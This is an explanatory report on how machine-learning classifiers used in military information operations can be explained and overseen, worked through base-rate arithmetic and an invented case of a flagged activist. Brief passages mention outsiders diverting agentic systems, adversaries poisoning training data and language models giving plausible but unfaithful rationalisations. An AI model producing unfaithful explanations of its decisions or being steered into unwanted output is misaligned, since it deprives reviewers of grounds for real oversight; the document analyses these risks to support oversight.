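# Explainability of Machine-Learning Decisions in Military Information Operations, and the Case for Transparent Automated Screening

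## Information operations and the decisions handed to machine learning

An information operation is a planned military effort to affect what an audience or an adversary perceives, decides or does through information, or to counter such an effort. CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, an overview from a US Defense Department technical information centre, traces early examples of the practice to Sun Tzu in the 5th century BC. On social media, a campaign can now run through thousands of accounts and millions of posts, more than any staff can read. Armed forces therefore use or want machine learning, which is software that infers a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Such software can sort posts, pick out suspicious accounts, divide a population into audiences and draft messages for each. It often returns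 only a score, so the field of explainability tries to supply the reasons that planners, commanders, lawyers and inspectors need to check its decisions.

Several terms overlap with information operations. The *information environment* consists of the people, media, networks and machines through which information travels, and the habits and beliefs that shape how people interpret it. *Psychological operations* directly address chosen foreign audiences with messages meant to change how they feel and act. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) calls them military information support operations, or MISO. *Strategic communications* is wider and mostly open. A government or an alliance coordinates its statements and actions to serve the same aims, and diplomats and press officers do as much of the work as soldiers.

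*Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), a brief from the policy research organisation RAND, describes "information operations" as an outdated term in US doctrine and uses "influence activities" instead. The brief relies on the 2022 joint manual on information, under which US forces use information to affect the perceptions, attitudes, decisions and behaviour of "relevant actors", a class that includes automated systems as well as people. The manual calls an individual or group selected for influence a "target audience". *Audience targeting*, choosing which people or groups a message should reach, is therefore different from choosing objects or persons for physical attack, though soldiers use the word "targeting" for both. Title 10 of the US Code still uses the older term, providing for a Principal Information Operations Advisor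 to the Secretary of Defense.

### Detecting a campaign and conducting one

Some information operations detect hostile campaigns and others run campaigns of their own, and the two kinds need different things from a model. RAND describes two hostile campaigns. In Doppelgänger, a Russian company called the Social Design Agency spread pro-Russian narratives through cloned websites that mimicked news media and government agencies. Spamouflage, a Chinese group, was behind nearly 5,000 fake accounts that posed as American voters. A defender needs to know whether such accounts and sites are genuine and whether someone is coordinating them. If the model errs, a genuine user may be listed as a hostile agent, or a campaign may continue undetected. A force running its own campaign needs to know whom it might sway and with what words, and if the model errs, people receive messages they should not have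 been sent.

In public, senior officers tend to stress the defensive side. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads SOCOM, told a symposium in Honolulu in August 2026 that adversaries using simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said his own staff had played tricks with deepfakes that an outsider probably could not have spotted, and he called "early credible illumination" of hostile behaviour a critical advantage. The article mentions no detection system that SOCOM has fielded for this purpose. A former State Department official told Defense One that the government was "largely flying blind" because the federal offices that used to watch for foreign influence no longer exist.

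The same tools can serve both offence and defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of generative AI are "two sides of the same coin". The research toolkit WatchOwl is an example of this overlap, although its makers present it as a defence. *Machine Intelligence to Detect, Characterise, and Defend against Influence Operations* (Volkova, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes models that detect misleading and falsified content on Twitter, measure how fast and how far it spreads, and separate the reactions of bots from those of humans. The toolkit also profiles what the paper calls vulnerable subpopulations, including their demographics. These profiles can help a defender decide whom to warn or a campaigner decide whom to approach.

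Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a civilian laboratory, built WatchOwl, and the US Department of Energy sponsored the paper. BigDATAwire (2021) reported that Volkova's team was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tracking misinformation. No published account shows a military unit using WatchOwl.

### What armed forces have and what they want

The most detailed public statement of demand comes from a SOCOM document, reported by Sam Biddle of The Intercept in August 2025, that lists technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. For MISO, SOCOM wants "agentic" systems, in which language models carry out a series of steps with little human direction, to scrape the information environment, analyse it and reply to posts in line with its objectives. It wants to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to access the profiles and networks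 of people who try to discredit its messages, so that it can tailor a message to that person or group. It also wants models of entire societies on which planners could test campaigns before running them. SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that the command develops and uses AI under a Defense Department framework that requires human oversight and decision-making, and that its internet operations do not target the American public.

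The list is evidence only of what the command would like, not of whether anyone can build it. The same caution applies to SOCOM's other public documents. Its broad agency announcement is a standing call for proposals, not an order for a working system, and SOCOM describes it as covering basic, applied and advanced research. The command's interest in deepfakes appeared in an amendment to that call, reproduced in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* covered a later amendment that added more AI and autonomy.

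For RAND's July 2025 brief on acquiring generative AI, researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop with people who do influence work. They concluded that the Defense Department needs generative AI, models that produce new text, images or sound, for analysis, planning and assessment, but is acquiring it poorly. RAND found no department-wide plan, too little user training, unclear authorities and no standardised criteria for assessing the tools. The lack of criteria is the most troublesome gap for explainability, because a unit that cannot say what a good output looks like has little basis for holding a vendor to account. RAND recommends guidelines for using AI-generated outputs but does not specify what they should contain.

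Evidence about live operations has to come from outside researchers. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, traced seven news-style websites that she links to the Pentagon and that reach foreign readers mainly through paid advertising. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor behind an openly acknowledged set of military news sites that began in 2008, is the verified buyer of Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta notes that the advertising trail does not prove tasking, editorial control or command authority. She cites Biddle's finding that at least one of the sites put an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram, but she does not report that the operators had their own model for sorting accounts or choosing audiences. The sites do show how a campaign now finds its audience, and commercial models already carry out several steps of that work.

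### From collection to measured effect

A campaign, or the defence against one, passes through a chain of decisions, and a model can take part in each.

The first decision is what to collect. A model filters posts by identifying their language, ranking them by relevance and discarding those that rank low. Its mistakes are hard to notice because the wrongly discarded posts are missing from the data. If the filter handles a community's dialect poorly, that community drops out of the data, and no later step can restore it. Procurement adds to the problem. According to RAND's *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace*, units across the US Army buy data feeds and analytic tools ad hoc, with no single programme in charge, so two units may study the same population through different filters.

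Once material has been collected, a model may label a post (misleading or accurate, organic or coordinated) or an account (covert or ordinary), and these are separate questions. One of the seven sites, Entorno Diario, published for Latin American readers and repeatedly criticized China's role in the region. DiResta checked 42 of its promoted articles, partly with two language models, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of stories and what the headlines implied, so a classifier that looks for false statements would pass nearly all of the articles. When users on X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about the posts, it assessed the individual claims but never identified the sites as US-funded in the replies DiResta reviewed. False positives do more harm to individuals. For example, a retired teacher who often reposts material about Ukraine could be recorded as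 a suspected foreign agent.

Models can also group people into named audience segments, by clustering accounts that behave alike or by estimating traits such as age, language or political leaning. These segments are hard to verify, since there may be no correct number of audiences in a country, and people who use the same hashtag may have little else in common. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, a former Pentagon adviser, worries about planners who rely on a language model to understand a country they hardly know. He told The Intercept that the model's output is likely to match what they already want to hear.

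Targeting turns an audience segment into a list of recipients. The most precise targeting DiResta found in the advertising records was by region. Al-Fassel, in Arabic, ran separate campaigns for Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, and Kontur Novosti, in Russian, targeted Ukrainian provinces including Kharkiv and Odessa. Within a chosen region, the platform's own machine-learning ad-delivery system determines which individuals see the advertisement, and the advertiser does not learn why. SOCOM wants to target individuals itself, including anyone "attempting to counter or discredit our messages", a description that fits a journalist or fact-checker as easily as a hostile operative. US law and Pentagon policy generally bar military propaganda aimed at Americans, and the Principal Information Operations Advisor is responsible for keeping material for foreign audiences away from US persons, so a model that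 wrongly predicts where someone lives can lead the command to break its own rules.

A generative model can produce the message itself, as text, a picture or a translation. It may hallucinate, stating something false that nobody intended, and Khlaaf points out that an outsider can divert an agentic system into producing material its owner never wanted. These faults matter more when the audience is civilian than when it is enemy soldiers. RAND mentions Ghost Machine, an Army-built tool for deceiving enemy soldiers, and Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. For civilian audiences, The Intercept cites a 2024 Reuters investigation into a clandestine Defense Department campaign that disparaged a Chinese Covid vaccine in Asia. Human decisions about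 what to say caused the damage in that campaign, and a model that drafts faster would have produced more of the same material.

The last step is measuring effect. A model can estimate sentiment, count reactions or predict how an audience would respond. Entorno Diario's 227 posts on X drew more than 56 million views, while 135 posts with similar content from its English-language twin drew 2,426. DiResta infers that somebody bought the larger number of views. Anyone who fed those views into a model as a sign of persuasion would conclude that the campaign worked and should grow. "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, citing a Chinese network of supposedly 200,000 fake accounts that had spent months talking to nobody. A wrong measurement does more harm than most errors in the chain because it shapes what the unit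 collects and whom it addresses next.

### What a flag is worth

Much of this chain depends on classification. A *classifier* is a model that assigns an item, such as a post or an account, to a category, usually based on a score. In an invented example, a military unit watches 1,000,000 accounts. A hostile service covertly runs 2,000 of them, and the unit does not know which.

Engineers describe each account by its *features*, measurable properties such as posts per hour, the longest silence in a day, the age of the account, or how often it shares a link within minutes of certain other accounts. Analysts examine a few thousand accounts by hand and give each one a *training label*, covert or ordinary. A learning procedure then adjusts the model until accounts labeled covert tend to score high and those labeled ordinary tend to score low. The procedure treats the labels as correct, so the analysts'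 mistakes carry over into the model.

The trained model gives each of the million accounts a *score*, say between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes. The unit sets a *threshold*, and every account that scores above it gets a *flag*. In *automated screening*, a machine sorts a large number of items in this way into those flagged for human review and those passed over.

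Three rates measure how well the classifier's flags match reality. *Recall* is the share of covert accounts that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of ordinary accounts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are covert. For example, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90% of covert accounts and 1% of ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
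|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly run | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,780 | 988,220 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,780 flagged accounts, 1,800 are covert, so precision is about 15%, and more than five in six flagged accounts belong to ordinary users. The classifier is correct on about 99% of all accounts, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.8%, so overall accuracy is a poor figure to give a commander.

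The cause is the *base rate*, the share of covert accounts in the pool. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With *b* at 0.2%, ordinary accounts so outnumber covert ones that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the covert accounts. In a pool where half the accounts are covert, the same classifier's precision rises to about 99%. A higher threshold would also raise precision but lower recall, and the best setting depends partly on how many flags the reviewers can handle.

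### The 86% detector

Published figures look far better than 15%. MIT's Reconnaissance of Influence Operations project identified disinformation accounts with 96% precision in the days before the 2017 French election, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we stem the spread of disinformation online?* (2021). *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a blog post by the US defence contractor Two Six Technologies, presents six models that identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese "inauthentic" accounts on X, with data from 2024 to 2026. The company reports average precision of 86% and average recall of 83%, with no model below 79% precision or 77% recall.

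Comparing this with the invented case requires knowing what share of the test accounts was inauthentic. The methodology note in the blog post does not give that share, and refers readers to a fuller report that the company supplies on request. The missing share matters a good deal, which can be shown by treating the averages as a single model's, working out the false-positive rate that each possible test set would imply, and applying that model to the million accounts.

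| Inauthentic share of the test set | Implied false-positive rate | Precision on the million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5% | about 1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | about 10% |
| 0.2% | 0.03% | 86% |

The headline figure is therefore compatible with both an excellent detector and one that would overwhelm a screening unit with false alarms. The detector probably performs better than in the top row. Two Six found its accounts through pro-Russia and pro-China hashtags, so the ordinary users in its pool were presumably people who post about the same subjects as the covert accounts and are harder to distinguish from them than random users are. The false-positive rate may well be lower in a general population, but the base rate would be lower too. The company counts between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts for each country, which is much less than 0.2% of a platform with hundreds of millions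 of users.

Estimates from elsewhere do not settle the base rate, because they depend on what one counts. *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (2025), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports that about 7.9% of interactions across ten platforms showed statistical signs of coordination. That figure is a share of interactions, not accounts, and covers only the interactions the centre chose to track.

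Two Six also has a commercial interest in this technology. A sponsored post in Breaking Defense (2026) promotes the company's Sentr, an AI "command center" that identifies propaganda, helps draft replies and distributes them. The figures are still worth considering, but this interest is a reason to want a test set from an independent source.

Even a correct flag does not show that a government runs the account. Two Six Technologies counts an account as inauthentic if it shares pro-Russia or pro-China content, claims no official tie, and either posts automatically or misrepresents who runs it. An enthusiast who automates his own pro-Beijing posts would meet this definition. The company says it does not attribute the accounts to either government, so an officer who reads a flag as "Russian state operation" is making an inference that the model's output does not support. The method also does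 not cover accounts that pose as citizens of another country and never mention Russia, Ukraine or China.

The behaviour that the features measure is also changing. Between 2024 and 2026, the accounts that Two Six tracked halved their output and slowed their posting, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping human would. A classifier that relied on round-the-clock posting in 2024 would need another sign by 2026, and an analyst who sees only the score cannot tell which sign it is using.

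## Why a model's decision may have no reason that people can state

An analyst who sees only a score of 0.93 beside an account will want to know why the model gave it. She could want any of several kinds of explanation, and *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, a conference paper on human-machine teams, reports that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) do not agree on what to call them. This disagreement matters in procurement because a vendor can deliver one kind of explanation to a buyer who expected another.

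*Transparency* concerns the record around a model, such as what data its makers used, who set the threshold and how often the model errs. A model has *interpretability* when a trained person can follow its calculation from input to output. *Explainability* is the ability to account for an output in a way the recipient can understand and use, whether the account comes from the model's own workings or from a separate method applied afterwards. *Justification* concerns whether people have good enough grounds for what they do in response to an output.

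A system can have the first of these qualities and lack the rest. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, gives the example of a political declaration on military AI that the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023. It commits them to transparent and auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation but does not mention explainability. An auditor could read every document the declaration calls for and still not know why one account scored 0.93.

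Maathuis (2022), in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, knew of no definition of explainable AI (XAI) for military cyber operations, so she proposed one, in which XAI supplies "reasons and facts for the functional mechanism, decisions, and results" of the AI systems used there. The dictionaries she consulted said an explanation can be a reason, a fact or an excuse, and she kept the first two. She also lists justification as a separate aim from understanding and communication. Her concept paper draws on existing literature and deals mainly with choosing targets for cyber weapons, though it includes altering an audience's behaviour among the possible effects.

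A true explanation of a model's decision can be a poor ground for action. Suppose a classifier gives an account a high score mainly because it posts in Persian during office hours in Tehran, and someone correctly reports this to the analyst. This explanation does not justify recording the owner as an agent of the Iranian government, because a great many ordinary Iranians fit the same description. Conversely, if independent tests had found that nine in ten of a model's flags were right, the analyst could justify a second look at any flagged account without an explanation. She could not justify much more than that, because the tests measure accuracy across a batch of accounts and give little information about a particular owner.

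Even a stated reason may not explain a decision. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank customer who asks why she cannot have a loan and is told that the algorithm produced a "no". They argue that this is a reason, but that it explains as little as a parent's "because I said so". They say a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. A score alone fails the second condition. The third is rather lenient for military use. A rough answer may be enough for a customer who wants to reapply, but an inspector who suspects that a model penalises a language needs to know what actually produced the output. An explanation that meets this stricter standard is usually called *faithful*.

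### Concealment, lack of knowledge and mismatch

Much of the later literature on opacity starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, lists her three types of opacity as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. In the Lieber Institute post, Sullivan expects military systems to have all three. He is writing about attacks and gives no example from influence work, but the three types are not specific to weapons.

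Some opacity is deliberate concealment. A company may protect a trade secret, or an armed force may classify a model so that opponents cannot study it, which Sullivan considers appropriate. The remedy is permission to inspect the model, so explanation techniques cannot remove this kind of opacity, though they can get around it a little. Maathuis notes that some post-hoc methods need no access to a model's internal parameters. An officer who can submit test accounts to a vendor's model can therefore learn something about its behaviour, but not where the labels came from. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) builds on Burrell's principle that different opacities need different remedies, and adds further kinds, including one that arises when a regulated body oversees itself. A vendor that grades its own detector and withholds the test data comes close to this.

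A model's decision can be hard to understand because the reader lacks technical knowledge. A commander who does not know the term "false-positive rate" cannot use even an excellent validation report. Training helps, and so can an explanation that puts the calculation into words he knows. Explanation techniques probably help most with this problem. But expertise also has limits, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out. A large model has so much training data and so many weights and interconnections that even a specialist could not work through them.

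Mismatch remains even when nothing is secret and the reader is an expert. Burrell places it between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The dimensions are the many numbers that a model handles at once. A neural network, the usual design for large models, receives an account as a list of numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Each unit in the network multiplies these numbers by weights that it acquired in training, adds a constant *c*, and passes the sum through a simple function *g*:

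*h* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*)

The results go to another layer of units, which repeats the procedure, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, the score. An engineer can print every *w* and every *h* but cannot say what most of them stand for. One unit may respond to a mix of posting rate, account age and frequent use of a certain emoji, a combination that has no name, and the score may depend on thousands of such units together. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, a study of automated content analysis on civilian platforms, likewise report that a network's intermediate steps typically do not correspond to judgments a human would make.

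An explanation technique cannot remove this mismatch, though it can replace the real account with a simpler one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, argues that this creates a dilemma, because readable explanations often obscure the true mechanism and people cannot understand faithful ones. The paper does not measure this. The claim is plausible for large networks, but it does not hold for a weighted sum of a dozen features, where a trained person can read the faithful account directly.

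### What influence detection adds

A bank can learn which payments were fraudulent from customer complaints, but covert operators do not confirm an analyst's guesses, so anyone training a detector to find them has to get labels elsewhere. Public evidence on how people do this comes from civilian research, much of which uses labels from platforms.

The main source is an archive that Twitter released. It contains more than 141 datasets on operations in 21 countries, collected from 2008 to 2021, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023). A positive label means that Twitter suspended the account. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) describes the rule behind the suspensions, which bans artificially amplifying conversations through multiple accounts, fake accounts or automation. The rule is public in this broad form, but the datasets contain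 only the accounts' posts, so a model trained on them has no access to the evidence that persuaded Twitter's investigators.

The labels can also cover posts that were not part of an operation. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) covers 26 of the campaigns, which Twitter attributed to 16 state actors, and includes the entire timeline of every account in each campaign. If an operator hijacked somebody's account, the original owner's holiday posts would have the same label as the propaganda.

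To build a control group of ordinary accounts, researchers at Indiana University looked for users who had posted the operators' hashtags on the same dates, and collected up to 100 tweets from each. Matching on hashtags keeps a model from merely learning the topic, but it does not prove that every user in the control group is innocent. The archive also holds each operator's full history. Unless researchers trim it to match the controls, a model could separate the two groups by the number of tweets alone, which would give it excellent test results but make it useless afterwards.

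Accounts that the platform missed cause the opposite error. In June 2020 Twitter added to its archive 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) reports another 7,973 accounts that its researchers found active on Twitter and suspected of belonging to Turkish operations. If the researchers were right, a training set that counts every account Twitter left up as ordinary would teach a model to find accounts like those Twitter caught and to pass over thousands of other covert ones.

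Many features are *proxies*, measurable properties that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Language stands in for nationality, and posting hours stand in for a time zone, then a country, and finally allegiance to its government. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), a study centred on civilian criminal justice, stresses that classifiers work by correlation, not causation. Training can produce a rule that fits most of the training data but misjudges a nurse in Berlin who posts in Russian after her night shift.

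Analysts often want to know a person's intention, which no feature records. Twitter's rule depends on whether amplification is artificial, but a hundred people who paste the same sentence may be paid to do it or may belong to a parents' association. Shenkman and colleagues describe a photo of baked goods that is innocent on one account and advertises drugs on another. A model that receives only the photo has no access to the setting that distinguishes the two uses.

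Even a sound rule can become outdated, a problem that engineers call *drift*. Error rates measured in testing hold only if future data follow the same distribution as the test data. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test that performs well on teenagers but may perform worse on middle-aged women. Influence campaigns constantly break this condition. A detector trained during an election may be used during a war the following year, when the slogans and accounts are different. Opponents also break the condition deliberately, which may be why the accounts that Two Six Technologies tracked slowed their posting. Maathuis adds that military models in general face the risk that an adversary will poison their training data so that they learn the wrong rule. After enough such changes, an explanation that was correct last year may describe behavior now found only among genuine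 users.

Audience segments are even harder to explain, because clustering starts without labels. In a common version, an analyst chooses the number of groups, and the method puts accounts with similar numbers together. The output is a group identified only as "segment 7". Someone reads forty of its accounts, decides that they belong to disaffected young men and writes that into the plan, and from then on the staff write for that audience. The name is that person's guess, and the method provides no rationale to check it against. Another month of data might split or dissolve the segment. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the word "deep" for roughly this problem, in which it is unclear what information the data hold and whether a result would survive new methods or more data.

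### The activist and the network

In an invented case, one of the million accounts in the earlier example belongs to Leyla, who campaigns against a mine near her town. She has a day job, so she posts between eight and eleven at night, and she copies slogans from a handout the organisers give every volunteer. A foreign service also campaigns against the mine, because the mine embarrasses the government. Its operators post in the evening, when local readers are online, and copy from the same handout. The unit's threshold is 0.8, and Leyla's account scores 0.93.

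To find the model's reason, an engineer can rerun it on altered versions of her account.

| | Different hours | The network's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Different phrases | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The network's phrases | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Changing the hours lowers Leyla's score by 0.73, and changing the phrases instead lowers it by 0.78. Either change removes the flag, so each feature appears to account for nearly the whole score, and the two drops add up to far more than the 0.83 that separates her from an account with neither trait. Naming only the hours or only the phrases is therefore misleading, because the combination produced the score. That is easy to explain with two features. With four hundred interacting features, the full answer would be a list of combinations too long to read, and post-hoc methods such as LIME and Shapley values have to simplify it by their own built-in rules.

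Whether the reason was good depends on facts outside the model. Suppose that 400 accounts in the training data combined those hours with those phrases, and that 380 of them (95%) were covert. But the training data contained few volunteers from organised campaigns. In the live pool, the pattern fits 900 covert accounts and 3,000 genuine campaigners who work by day and copy from handouts. About 23% of accounts like Leyla's (900 out of 3,900) are therefore covert. The calculation inside the model is the same in both settings, but its result is now weak evidence against Leyla.

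Leyla could clear the matter up at once, but nobody tells her about the flag. The engineer can work out which combination produced the score but has never heard of the handout. A regional analyst might recognise the slogans if someone showed her the phrases and not just the number. The platform may have login records that would settle who runs the account, but it is outside the chain of command. The knowledge needed to judge the model's reason is therefore scattered among people who may never speak to each other. Even a crude explanation could help if it reached the regional analyst.

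### Whether the decision lacks logic

Cases like this can suggest that a model's decisions have no logic. That could mean that there is no reason at all why Leyla scored 0.93 or, more weakly, that a calculation produced the score but nobody can explain it in terms the people concerned can use.

Some writers come close to the strong reading. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle and holds that machine learning often involves both. The system determines part of its own program, and people may not know which parts come from their instructions, which follow logically from those instructions and which come from statistics in the data. In the Lieber Institute post, Sullivan quotes a scholar who says neural networks "are not intelligible no matter how much knowledge we possess".

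Neither passage shows that a reason is missing. We may not know where parts of a rule came from, but the rule still operates. A stored classifier that receives the same account twice will return the same score, unless its designers added randomness, and Leyla's score changed consistently with her hours and phrases. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) is more accurate in describing models whose logic may be "formally accessible" and still "cognitively opaque even to expert users".

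The strong reading is partly true. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes opaque AI as AI where it is unclear "how or why" it reaches certain decisions, and the two words can mean different things. The weights determine how a classifier reaches a decision. "Why" can also refer to what somebody took to count in favour of the decision, and in that sense there is no answer, because a classifier does not weigh considerations. Its output has causes, but a person has to supply the grounds by arguing that evening posts and shared slogans are good evidence of covert control, and that argument fails in Leyla's case.

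Still, the weak reading has the better support, and it changes what a buyer can reasonably ask for. If there were no reason to find, demanding one from a vendor would be pointless, and a unit could only decide whether to trust the model's record. If there is a calculation that is hard to translate, part of the problem is the effort of translating it. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys as saying that a process is opaque when the decision-maker cannot inspect its steps in time. The post treats this as a trade-off between the value of the output and the effort of inspecting the process, though it allows that the obstacle may sometimes be more fundamental. An engineer could spend a week on Leyla's account, but the classifier in the example raised 11,780 flags, which at fifteen minutes each would take one analyst about 74 working weeks.

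### Analysts who misreport their own reasons

Human minds are also often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves, as the Crooked Timber post says. Besold and Uckelman observe that many people are good at rationalising decisions after making them, especially intuitive ones. An analyst who flags Leyla on a hunch may write "coordinated posting pattern" in the file and sincerely believe that was her reason. If her superiors accept that, it seems unfair to demand more of a model. A language model would write a similar sentence on request, with no better guarantee that it reflects how the decision was made.

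Besold and Uckelman reply that people do not generally accept such rationalisations as adequate explanations. On that view, the objection reveals a weakness in human practice but does not justify lowering the standard for machines. A commentary from the United Nations University argues instead that institutions let people question a flawed human judgment, appeal against it and eventually overturn it, but that these ordinary means of challenge cannot keep up with a biased algorithm that handles millions of decisions a day.

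The point about scale seems right, because a model that misreads shared slogans can flag 3,000 campaigners in a night, while one analyst's prejudice affects only the accounts she reviews. The point about appeal is weaker for information operations than for public administration, because Leyla does not know that anyone has flagged her and so cannot appeal against the analyst or the model.

A colleague can tell the analyst about the handout and see whether she withdraws the flag, but the classifier cannot take the handout into account until someone retrains it or adds a feature that captures the difference. However, an engineer can test the classifier on a thousand altered versions of Leyla's account, and no analyst would read them all or judge the last as freshly as the first. The unit can run this test only if its contract lets someone submit altered accounts.

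## When human review of a model's output is real oversight

When The Intercept asked about its plans for AI in influence work, SOCOM pointed to a framework that requires human oversight. For Leyla, the campaigner whose account scored 0.93, that could mean an analyst who reads her posts for an hour or one who approves four hundred flags in a morning. A log would record both as human review, but only the first analyst is likely to find out that Leyla is genuine.

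Human review is real oversight when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. This is usually called *meaningful human control*. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish trace the term's popularity to the organisation Article 36 and note that much of the literature concerns autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on a definition, but a NATO research group uses a working description that requires people to be able to make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. The opposite is *nominal* control, in which an organisation includes a person to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, but that person has little or no influence over the system.

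An earlier NATO team divided control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. An analyst may be entirely free to reject Leyla's flag and still have no time to look at it. Understanding the system includes understanding why it makes its recommendations, so under this scheme opacity reduces control but does not eliminate it.

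### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Military writers often describe human control by a person's position relative to a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Kosack and Krüger, of the German Aerospace Center, describe four positions in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*. A person *in the loop* can control each step. A person *on the loop* has less control, but usually supervises the system and can intervene. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. A human *in command* decides only when and how to use the system. Kosack and Krüger hold that control can be meaningful only when a person is in the loop or on it.

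An analyst who must confirm every flag before anyone acts on it is in the loop. If flagged accounts go straight onto a watch list and a supervisor can halt the process, the supervisor is on the loop. One unit can occupy several positions at once. In the earlier example, the analyst who confirms each of the 11,780 flags is out of the loop for the other 988,220 accounts, including 200 covert ones, because she has no part in what happens to them.

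Boardman and McNeish also think the picture is too simple. Real-time supervision may be impossible because communications fail, the system works too fast or there are too many outputs for people to process. A commander then has to exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and how the system may operate and setting the conditions for shutting it down. A threshold is this kind of control, and it may be the only one for the 988,220 accounts.

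Both papers come from an October 2024 NATO symposium on human control in information warfare. According to the executive summary, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, such control is now a practical matter as well as a philosophical one, because forces need it to interpret data and coordinate effects. The summary calls for "robust evaluation metrics" for control but proposes none. Without a metric, a buyer cannot tell whether one review procedure gives an analyst more control than another.

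A 2026 report from the same organisation, summarised by Nordic Defence Sector, treats control as part of a system of people, organisations and technology. It lists 17 possible methods for securing that control, from design guidelines to organisational training and measures of how well operators understand their situation. A "holistic bowtie model" relates methods for individuals to those for systems, organisations and society. The organisation's research group offers no universal solution and hopes that others will develop the methods further. The report is useful mainly because it shifts attention from the person reviewing the output to the contract, staffing and training, since the reviewer can do little if any of these was wrong. It does not establish how much control is enough for a particular classifier.

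### The argument against approving a bare score

A stricter test comes from asking what a reviewer would need in order to say no. The argument runs as follows.

1. To oversee a model's output, a person must have the power to reject it for cause.
2. A cause requires either the model's reasons or independent evidence.
3. An opaque score supplies neither.
4. Approving an opaque score is therefore not oversight.

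The power to reject a model's flags is worth little if the reviewer has no basis for choosing which ones to reject. Suppose an analyst rejects half of the 11,780 flags at random. About 5,890 remain, of which some 900 are covert accounts. Because she rejected covert and ordinary accounts at the same rate, precision is still about 15% after thousands of rejections.

It is less clear that oversight requires rejecting individual outputs. Suppose a commander has 200 randomly chosen flags investigated, learns that 170 of the accounts are ordinary, and raises the threshold for flagging. He has overseen the classifier without ruling on any single account, but he still rejected a setting for a reason. The premise therefore holds if "output" can mean a batch of flags as well as a single flag. However, he has not reviewed Leyla's case, and her account may still be flagged under the new threshold.

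The claim that a cause needs reasons or independent evidence overlooks the model's record. A reviewer who knows that 15% of the flags are correct has good cause to refuse to list anyone based on a flag alone, even if she knows nothing else about the model or the account. One could call the error rate independent evidence, but it applies equally to every flag, so it cannot help her distinguish Leyla from a covert operator.

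Decision-makers may want more than the premise requires. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy research institute, describes decision-makers who needed to understand why a system recommended something before they could have some confidence in it. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of human experts, which they likewise did not accept automatically.

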